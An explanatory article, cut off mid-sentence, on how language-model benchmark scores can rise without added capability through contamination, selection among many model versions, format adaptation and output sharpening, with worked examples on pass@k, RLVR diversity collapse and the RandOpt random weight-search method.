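# Benchmark overfitting in language models: how narrower outputs can raise scores without adding capability

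## What it means to optimise a model's weights for a benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. Benchmark overfitting is a gain in that score that does not carry over to new questions or tasks testing the same ability. A score can rise because the model solves problems it could not solve before, or because it gives its most likely answer more consistently, in the format the grader expects, without being able to solve any new problems. A higher score therefore does not by itself show that the model has become more capable.

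The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reduces benchmarking to a split of the data. Model builders may do anything they like with the training set, and the test set is used to rank the resulting models. Such rankings have been influential. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to 2012, when a neural network easily beat other methods on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. The split works as long as nobody trains on the test set or tunes to it. Both have become hard to rule out with language models, because the training text comes from much of the public web and developers repeatedly adjust a finished model with benchmark scores in mind.

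### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete answer gives the probability of that answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could write to a question, right and wrong.

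A tester turns this distribution into particular answers by decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so in principle it gives the same answer on every run. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature favours the likely tokens even more strongly, and raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance. A grader then looks for the final answer in the text and compares it with the key, or runs a submitted program against tests. If the grader cannot find a correct answer, the response usually counts as wrong.

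Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Its value depends on what counts as an outcome. If a model words its solutions in many ways but almost always reaches the same number, its distribution over texts has high entropy while its distribution over final answers has almost none.

Studies of this subject often use two measures of success: pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used both to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Some problems were much harder for the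 model than others. On three that the paper prints, the chance that a single sample passed the tests was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The best sampling temperature also depended on the measure. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures give more varied answers, which helps when only one has to be correct. Pass@k at large k is also called coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many tries.

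Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among the k samples. Majority vote avoids this assumption by sampling several answers and returning the most frequent one. Another method is to choose using the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues tried this with a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct functions. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of the problems, and picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token from a hundred solved 44.5%. Favouring high-probability outputs therefore raised the score by almost seven points without changing the weights, though the result was still far below the 77.5% that a perfect chooser would have reached.

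### Ways of changing the weights

Weight-space optimisation is any search over a model's weights that keeps the changes that raise a chosen score. Methods differ mainly in how they find those changes.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model. For each example, it computes the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust every weight to make the example answer more probable. The benchmark can influence training through the choice of examples and when to stop.

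Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. Its training questions came partly from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks. For GSM8K, the check extracted the final number and compared it with the known answer, so the reward depended on where the model put the number as well as on whether it was right. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by RLVR.

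The most common RLVR algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The group average replaces the second network that GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needs to estimate the expected reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because otherwise every answer in the group receives the same reward.

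Evolution strategies (ES) optimise a model's weights without gradients. They make many copies of the model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, score every copy, and move the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Then they repeat this from the new weights.

Random perturbation with selection makes many randomly altered copies of the model in a single round and keeps the ones that score best. RandOpt, one such method, also chooses each answer by a vote among the copies it kept.

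Model merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones trained from the same base model, for instance by averaging them. A builder who tries many mixtures and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score is also searching weight space, even though no training takes place.

In all of these procedures, the score shows whether a change helped but not why. Learning a new method for solving equations and stating the final number more consistently both raise the score, and the search keeps either change.

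### Three routes to an inflated score

The best-known route is contamination, in which test items get into the training data and the model recalls them. This can be deliberate, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists unintentional sources, including scraped copies of the benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and fine-tuning sets that contain similar material. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public models for contamination by giving each one a test question and letting it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions that were not in its prompt, along with their solutions and even a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from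 85.2 to 68.6 and it dropped from first of the four to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This correction can lower a score too much, since a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, but it also misses leaks that are not word-for-word matches.

The top score on a benchmark can be too high even if no questions have leaked, because it is selected from many scores. Each score depends partly on which questions were drawn, and the draw probably favoured the top scorer. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the excess by repeatedly resampling the questions and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 competing entries, the excess was 0.9 points for the two leaders, which scored 79.2%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times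 in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from about 0.1 to 3.9 points.

Selection also happens before a model is released. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4, under rules that let a provider publish only its best result. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. A developer who scores hundreds of perturbed copies of one model, or every checkpoint of one training run, is selecting in the same way. The copies tend to fail on the same questions, though, so their scores differ less by chance.

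The standard defence is to select a model on one set of questions and report its score on another. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saved a GRPO checkpoint after every step and chose the one that scored best on a separate pool of questions, which shared no items with its four test benchmarks. Choosing the checkpoint by its benchmark scores would have meant querying the same held-out set repeatedly, which *BAITBENCH* (2026) counts among the ways that test information reaches a model even when the training data are clean.

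The remaining route is to adapt the model to the benchmark's format and question types. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models that had not been instruction-tuned. At equal training compute, those trained after November 2023 beat the older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each task, and the gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero.

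Memorised answers are a poor explanation for the newer models' advantage on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when testers scored each possible answer by its probability. When the testers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, a gap about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice.

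Researchers disagree about whether this is cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and ask only that comparisons account for it. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and groups it with contamination as a way to cheat on evaluations. Either way, the benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 gives the example of MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images in which at least half the questions can be answered correctly without the image.

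A developer can remove every trace of the test set from the training data and still report a score inflated by selection or adaptation, because only contamination depends on leaked answers.

### Four things called diversity

Researchers use "diversity" and "variance" for several different quantities, and arguments about overfitting go wrong when they slide from one to another:

- the variety of one model's answers to one prompt, sampled repeatedly;
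- the variety among several models, such as the perturbed copies in an ensemble;
- the breadth of the training data;
- the statistical noise in a score, which comes from the limited number of questions and, if the tester samples, from the draw of answers.

From here on, output diversity means the variety of a model's answers to one prompt. Narrowing reduces it, and it is the main subject of what follows. A finding about output diversity is, by itself, weak evidence about the other three. For example, an ensemble can be diverse even if each member, decoded greedily, always gives the same answer to a given prompt. A model with no output diversity still has a noisy score, because 500 questions are only a sample of the questions one could ask.

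Broad training data and varied answers are also only loosely linked. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two branches of Olmo 3, an open family of models, and measured how much the meaning of 16 sampled answers varied. The Think branch learned from the reasoning of just two teacher models and lost 62% of the original variety during SFT. The Instruct branch, trained on material from many sources, had lost 38% after its own SFT. Yet by the end of training Think had lost 62% and Instruct 66%, so the broader data had not produced a more varied model. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct branch started from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint. The kind of variety measured also matters. On a creative-writing task, the Think model's vocabulary became much more varied than the original model's, while the content of its stories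 converged.

### What counts as real capability

Three tests distinguish a gain in capability from a mere increase in score. Each compares the trained model with its base model, which here means the model just before the training in question, including any earlier training.

One test of a benchmark gain is whether it holds on new problems of the same kind. *DeepSeekMath* reports encouraging results from reinforcement learning that used only questions related to GSM8K and MATH. The model improved on every mathematics benchmark in the comparison, including those whose questions were not used in that stage. Passing this test rules out simple recall, but it doesn't show whether the model learned anything new or became more consistent at what it could already do.

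A stricter test is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model could not. The result depends on how many attempts the base model gets. The HumanEval problem that Codex solved once in 200 tries would look impossible with only 16 samples, and a model trained to solve it every time would appear to have gained a new skill.

The last test is whether the model keeps its other abilities. *Tulu 3* found that RLVR on a single benchmark's training set raised the matching test score, but that a higher average across all evaluations "is not guaranteed". Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure some losses. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists less willingness to decline a question, poorer calibration (confidence that matches accuracy less well) and weaker adherence to instructions.

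A gain that fails the stricter test can still be useful. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished Think model solved 93% of problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, but both solved between 94% and 97% when given 16 attempts. They describe the difference as one of "reliability, not capability". A user who asks once and can't check the answer gets almost all the benefit of that improvement, even though the Think model can solve hardly any problems that the base model couldn't.

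## How a narrower output distribution raises a score

A model can become more reliable without becoming more capable, and this raises its pass@1 score because pass@1 averages the model's probability of answering each question correctly. A question the model answers correctly half the time adds half a mark to its expected score, and giving the correct answer more often adds more. Sharpening, which shifts probability toward the model's most likely answers, has this effect on any question where the correct answer is already the most likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that a model trained only on its own outputs cannot gain information it did not already contain. They attribute its improvement to sharpening, which makes good answers more likely to be sampled.

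The simplest formula for sharpening raises the probability of every answer to a power b and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_b(y) = p(y)^b / Σ p(z)^b

Here p(y) is the original probability of answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers z. Setting b to 1 changes nothing. If one answer is twice as likely as another, b = 2 makes it four times as likely and b = 4 makes it sixteen times as likely. As b grows, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. Raising b never changes the ranking of the answers or gives probability to an answer that had none.

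### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of problem. On 60% of the problems, a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. On the other 40%, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.1 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3.

| Sharpening | Pass@1 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 (untouched model) | 34% | 99.8% |
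| b = 2 | 40% | 87% |
| b = 4 | 52% | 61% |
| Total collapse onto the likeliest answer | 60% | 60% |

The untouched model's pass@1 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. With b = 2, the probabilities on the easier problems become proportional to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.66. On the harder problems, it falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The average goes up because the easier problems gain more than the harder ones lose.

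Pass@50 falls instead. The untouched model has a 0.5% chance of missing the correct answer to a harder problem 50 times in a row. After squaring, that chance is 33%, and after total collapse it is 100%. Real models show a similar pattern. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR score higher than their base models on pass@k when k is small, but lower when k is large.

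A majority vote over many samples from the model before training also scores about 60%, because the most common answer is correct on the easier problems and wrong on the harder ones. Training that raises pass@1 from 34% to 60% in this way therefore lets the model give the majority answer in a single sample, which saves computation but doesn't solve any new problems.

The 99.8% also needs careful reading, because a correct answer can turn up by luck. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a pass@50 of almost 100%. Yue and colleagues raise the same problem for mathematics, where faulty reasoning sometimes ends in the right number, so they checked some of the reasoning by hand. Programs are harder to get right by accident because they have to pass a set of tests.

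### Estimating pass@k from samples

In the example the probabilities are known. A tester has only samples, and the obvious way to estimate pass@k from them is biased. Suppose the tester draws n answers to a problem and c of them are correct. Putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues showed in the Codex paper. They used this estimator instead:

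pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The obvious method, 1 − (1 − 2/10)^5, gives 67%. The estimator is unbiased because each group of k samples is a fair trial of k attempts, and the formula averages over all the groups. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

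The samples have to be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and n must be at least k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be fairly large compared with k for a stable estimate, and criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases run on a single program, since those are not separate attempts. Even when used correctly, the formula gives zero if none of the n samples is right. In the example with b = 2, the model has a 2% chance of solving each of the harder problems per try, but a third of them would look unsolvable to a tester who drew 50 samples of each.

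### When sharpening lowers the score

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives the exact condition for sharpening to raise accuracy. For any question, the rate of change of accuracy with b equals the covariance between an answer's correctness and the logarithm of its original probability, measured under the current sharpened distribution. Accuracy therefore rises if correct answers tend to be more likely than wrong ones and falls if they tend to be less likely. At b = 1 in the example, the covariance is +0.17 on each easier problem and −0.14 on each harder one. The average, weighted 60% and 40%, is slightly positive.

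Whether sharpening raises or lowers the score depends on the mix of problems, and can also depend on how far the sharpening goes. Total collapse raises the score whenever the share of problems on which the likeliest answer is correct exceeds the model's original pass@1. If only 25% of the problems were of the easier kind, pass@1 would start at 20%, drop to 18% with b = 2, and reach 25% with total collapse. If 10% were of the easier kind, total collapse would lower the score from 14% to 10%.

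Tomihari and Sato tested the rule with artificial rewards, some of which rose with the model's log-probability and some of which fell. The benefit of sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance between reward and log-probability. They also sharpened a model with random weights, which raised the probability it assigned to its outputs but left its accuracy at zero.

The example treats each final answer as one outcome, but a language model assigns probabilities to whole texts. Suppose the correct number has a total probability of 0.5, spread over fifty different solutions with 0.01 each, and a wrong number has 0.3 in a single text. A majority vote picks the correct number. Squaring the probabilities of the texts gives the fifty correct solutions a combined weight of 0.005 and the wrong one 0.09, which makes the wrong number 18 times as likely as the correct one. Sharpening over texts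 can therefore do worse than voting when there are many ways to write a correct solution.

Low-temperature sampling is different again, because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) illustrates this with two-token texts, where "ab" has a weight of 0.40 and "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of whole texts favours starting with "a", by 0.16 to 0.125. Squaring the weights of the first token favours "b", by 0.25 to 0.16, because the weights of "ba" and "bb" are added before squaring. Low temperature can thus make the model choose an opening with many mediocre continuations. In the paper's tests, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges how helpful the answers are. It raised the same model's scores on mathematics, programming and science.

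### Why the baseline matters

If sharpening can raise a score without any training, part of a reported training gain may come from how the tester sampled the base model. At temperature 1, the base model gives its less likely answers in proportion to their probabilities. A trained model whose distribution is already narrow scores only slightly lower at that setting, so the measured gain includes an improvement that the base model would have shown at a lower temperature without training.

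Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, show how large this part can be. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model scored 49.6% with plain sampling and 78.5% after GRPO, a gap of 29 points. Lowering the base model's temperature raised its score to 69.0%, which reduced the gap to 9.5 points. Karan and Du also sampled approximately from the sharpened distribution over whole texts, with b = 4, by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and tending to keep the versions to which the base model assigned higher probability. This method used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and scored 74.8%, less than 4 points below the GRPO model, without additional training or an answer key.

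The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. GRPO seemed to help Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, on MATH500, where it scored 40.6% against 40.0% for plain sampling. Without GRPO, the same model scored 47.8% when sampled at low temperature.

Tomihari and Sato trained the sharpening into the model's weights. They sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to 500 training problems from the sharpened distribution and fine-tuned the model on them without checking whether they were correct, so the training added no information about which answers were right. Accuracy on MATH500 rose 13.5 points under plain sampling, from 50.8% to 64.3%, but only 3.9 points, from 68.3% to 72.2%, when the original and fine-tuned models were both sampled at a temperature of 0.25. The researchers could not fully rule out that the model had seen the benchmark in its original training, and all these models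 are small, so the effects may differ in size for other models.

Greedy decoding is a stricter baseline than temperature 1, but sharpening can raise scores further. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text, and finding that text can be computationally infeasible. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers and kept the most probable one, which often beat greedy decoding on the same model. A convincing comparison includes the base model's score at its best temperature and a majority-vote score.

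### The effect of format

Suppose a model reaches the correct answer on 80% of problems, but the grader can parse only 75% of its correct responses. The score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. Training that only teaches the model to put its answer in the expected place raises the score to 80%, even though the model solves no more problems than before.

Yue and colleagues note that base models often write unformatted or meaningless responses when the prompt contains no worked examples, though properly formatted ones appear with enough sampling. In one example from Tomihari and Sato, a response to a question about the corners of a parallelogram reached the correct value but ignored the required format, so the grader marked it wrong. Its reasoning was also unsound, so a more tolerant grader would have given credit for a doubtful solution.

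Sharpening alone can fix the format if the accepted format is already the more common one. In the example, squaring the probabilities of the two formats and renormalizing raises the share of responses the grader can parse from 75% to 90%, and the score from 60% to 72%. If the accepted format had a share of only 25%, the same step would reduce it to 10%. Training on the grader's reward works in both cases, because only responses in the accepted format receive any reward.

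Pass@k does not separate a format gain from other gains in reliability. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 60% to 80%, pass@10 barely changes, whatever caused the rise, because the model will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in ten attempts at either rate. To isolate the format effect, a tester can regrade the base model's responses with a grader that accepts more formats, or add an example of the expected format to the prompt.

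### Why training for reward narrows the outputs

The sharpening discussed so far has been deliberate. RLVR aims instead to make correct answers more probable, but its right-or-wrong reward does not distinguish between them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a model that always writes the same correct solution earns the same reward as one that spreads its probability over every correct solution. Maximising the reward alone therefore gives no incentive to keep a variety of solutions.

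Many training setups therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/p(y)) over the trained model's own answers, where π is the trained distribution and p the base distribution. It is zero when the two are identical. For a reward R and a penalty strength β, training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y))

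subject to the probabilities π(y) adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

R(y) − β (log(π(y)/p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log p(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant, and therefore

π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

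*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so their relative proportions stay the same. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.4, by a rarer method with probability 0.1, and fails with probability 0.5. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4 and the probabilities become 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, so the common method is still four times as likely as the rarer one. As β approaches zero, the probability of failure approaches zero and the probabilities of the two methods approach 0.8 and 0.2.

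In theory, RLVR with a KL penalty is quite different from sharpening. On the harder problems in the earlier example, β = 0.5 would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.45, while squaring the probabilities lowered it to 0.02. The two methods coincide only if the reward is the model's own log-probability, in which case Tomihari and Sato show that the optimum is the sharpened distribution with b = 1 + 1/β. The formula for the optimum also describes each training question separately. Test questions have no reward, and we can't use the formula to predict which part of the change will carry over to them.

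### How the rarer correct answers get lost

Training moves towards this optimum in small steps that favour answers that are already common. In a simplified model with one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, the gradient of the average reward for answer y is π(y) × (R(y) − average reward). For the problem with two methods, this is 0.20 for the common method and 0.05 for the rarer one. Both are correct, but the common method's gradient is four times as large, so its lead grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly attributes collapse to maximising average reward itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting it.

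Small samples make this worse. If training draws a group of eight answers per question, a correct answer with probability 0.1 is missing from 43% of groups, and one with probability 0.01 is missing from 92%. With the 64 samples per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the answer with probability 0.01 would still be missing from about half the groups. A correct answer that is missing from the group gets no direct reinforcement, and it tends to lose probability as the sampled correct answers gain it, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

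This continues after there is nothing left to gain in coverage. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a question with one success in eight samples has an estimated success rate of 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. The estimate is rough, but even a true rate of 1% would give 92%. Further training on such a question can make the model more reliable but can hardly extend what it can solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes, and the share of questions it answered correctly in at least seven of eight samples rose from 16% to 64%. The later passes made the model more reliable only on the training questions. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those questions rose from 69% to 77%, while its pass@1 on MATH500 stayed at about 72%.

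A weak KL penalty does little to protect the rarer answers. In the problem with two methods, dropping the rarer method increases the KL divergence by log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22, compared with keeping both in proportion. With β = 0.01, this lowers the objective by about 0.002, so a collapsed model that is right 0.3 percentage points more often still achieves a higher objective.

A model may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman built a tiny example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, in which a sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model could use only the middle token to choose the last one. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 0, 0, 0 alone, although the ideal distribution gives about half of its probability to the six correct sequences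 that don't repeat one token. A model of the same kind, which Dymetman computed by minimising the forward KL divergence, stayed much closer to the ideal mix, but only 39% of its sequences were correct. In this case, the model had to lose variety to become more accurate. Even when the model could represent the ideal distribution, it collapsed under a weak penalty because of the path that training took.

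Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, so an answer it no longer gives adds nothing. Forward KL averages over the base model's answers and grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero. In their experiments, the usual penalty left a single style of solution, while forward KL preserved several and improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO. Their claim that the usual penalty in theory forces a model onto a single solution is too strong, since its exact optimum keeps all the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model. The claim better describes what happens when models are limited and training is imperfect.

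### Selection bias

The best of many scores is usually partly luck, and this selection bias can be large when a search tries thousands of versions of a model. Suppose someone makes 5,000 altered copies of a model, all with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on the same 200 questions. The standard error of one score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 5,000 scores would be about 3.7 standard errors above the average. The best copy would score about 73%, 13 points above its true accuracy.

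Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real excess is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. If the correlation between their scores is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 13 points to 4. Using more questions also reduces the excess, to about 4 points with 2,000 questions and independent errors.

Usually some copies really are better, so the winner's score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the independent errors are still 3.5 points, and both follow a bell curve. The winner would then appear to be almost 15 points above the average, and about 4 of those points would be real. The search has found a better model, but its score on the selection questions exaggerates the improvement about fourfold.

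Testing on new questions of the same kind exposes selection bias, because the winner's luck does not repeat. If all 5,000 copies are equally good, the winner's score should fall from 73% to 60%. Gains from sharpening or a repaired format persist on new questions. With the same mix of difficulty, a model that gives only its most likely answers will still score about 60%, against 34% for the untouched model at temperature 1. To identify these gains, the tester has to give the untouched model a low temperature, a majority vote and a grader that can read its answers.

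## Random search in weight space: where the gains come from

The 5,000 altered copies and 200 questions in the last example match the settings of RandOpt, a method Gan and Isola (2026) introduced in *Neural Thickets*. RandOpt matched or beat reinforcement learning on most of their tasks, and they concluded that large models are surrounded by better versions of themselves in weight space. Later researchers reproduced the gains but found simpler ways to get them.

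### How RandOpt works

RandOpt starts from a finished model with weights θ and has four steps.

1. Make N copies of the model, usually 5,000. For each copy, draw a random number from a bell curve for every weight, multiply these numbers by a small scale σ (0.001, 0.002 or 0.003) and add them to the weights: θ' = θ + σε.
2. Let every copy answer the same 200 training questions and record its score.
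3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores, usually 50.
4. For each new question, let every remaining copy write one answer by greedy decoding, and return the most frequent answer.

All the copies can run at once because none depends on another's result. On a cluster of 200 chips, a search with 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes. After the search, however, every answer needs 50 runs of the model instead of one.

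On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, RandOpt raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.8% to 87.1%, while GRPO with the same training compute reached 83.2%. However, the GRPO model answered each question once, while RandOpt took a vote among 50 copies, which Gan and Isola acknowledge puts GRPO at a disadvantage. When they also gave 50 votes to a model trained with evolution strategies, it scored 87.9%. RandOpt did much worse with only its best copy than with all 50.

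### Density and specialisation

Gan and Isola explain these results by the geometry of weight space. In a small model, they argue, better weights are needles in a haystack, and finding them takes a guided search. Around a large pretrained model they form a thicket, so random guesses soon hit some. To measure how common they are, Gan and Isola define the solution density:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

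The density is the probability that a random weight perturbation ε, with σ = 0.005, raises the benchmark score s by at least the required improvement m. In the Qwen2.5 family, the density increased with model size for several values of m. From the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of 500 perturbations that matched or beat the original score rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

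Under this definition, any perturbation that improves the score counts as a solution, even one that only makes the model put its answer in the right place. Gan and Isola accept this, and use "expert" to mean a copy that does well on the benchmark for any reason.

Their second measure, spectral discordance, describes how much the rankings of perturbations differ between tasks. They ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Spectral discordance is 1 minus the average of these correlations, so it is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are, on average, unrelated. Discordance rose with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the perturbations are specialists that improve one task and tend to hurt others.

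The evidence for specialists is weaker than the evidence for density. A discordance near 1 means that success on one task barely predicts success on another, not that improving on one task harms performance on another. The rankings also compare perturbations with each other, not with the original model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 64% of perturbations at least equalled the original on GSM8K and 60% did on Countdown, so at least 24% must have done so on both. Chance also raises discordance. If all the perturbed copies were equally good, chance alone would rank them differently on each task, and discordance would be close to 1.

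A small experiment suggests where thickets come from. Gan and Isola perturbed the weights of a simple network designed to continue curves. When the network was untrained, small perturbations hardly changed its predictions. After training on several types of curve, such as waves and straight lines, the perturbed networks continued the same opening in different ways, and a few fitted a straight test line well. After training on straight lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so perturbing it brought no improvement. In this experiment, random search helped by choosing among continuations the network had already learned.

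### How much of the gain was formatting

Gan and Isola checked whether their method improved only the format of the answers. They compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with its RandOpt ensemble on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, using a strict grader that accepted a number only in the required place, after a marker. The first figure below is calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Original model | RandOpt ensemble | Share of questions |
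|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 55.4% |
| Right number, rejected format | Correct | 19.0% |
| Wrong number | Correct | 12.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.7% |

The ensemble's accuracy is 86.7% (the sum of the first three rows), and the original model's score under the strict grader is 56.1% (the sum of the first and last rows). The gain is therefore 30.6 points, and format fixes account for 19.0 of them, or 62%. Gan and Isola report that format fixes also made up a large portion of GRPO's gain.

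The same paper also gives this model a base score of 79.8% on GSM8K, alongside an experiment in which Gan and Isola fine-tuned the original model on answers from the 50 selected copies. The resulting single model scored 84.3%. Gan and Isola do not explain why the two base scores differ, but the most likely reason is that a more tolerant grader produced the higher one. Adding the 19.0 points of correctly solved but badly formatted answers to the lower base score of 56.1% gives 75.1%. The decomposition has no category for questions that the original model solved in a rejected format but the ensemble got wrong, so these could account for the other 4.7 points.

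On this reading, the gain in solved problems is about 7 points, not 30. The 12.3% of newly correct answers would also come with losses of about 5%, well above the reported 0.7%.

Gan and Isola describe the newly correct answers as solutions to problems that the original model could not solve. Their comparison does not establish this, because it compares one greedy answer with a vote of 50.

### Random biases on a frozen model

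Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reran RandOpt with the original code, confirmed that it works, and then tested how much of the model it has to change. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% on Countdown with greedy decoding and 90.8% with RandOpt. Perturbing only one component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of that gain.

Next they left all the weights unchanged. Before a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives every token a raw score, called a logit. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number for every token in the vocabulary and added these numbers, multiplied by a scale σ, to the logits:

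ℓ' = ℓ + σε

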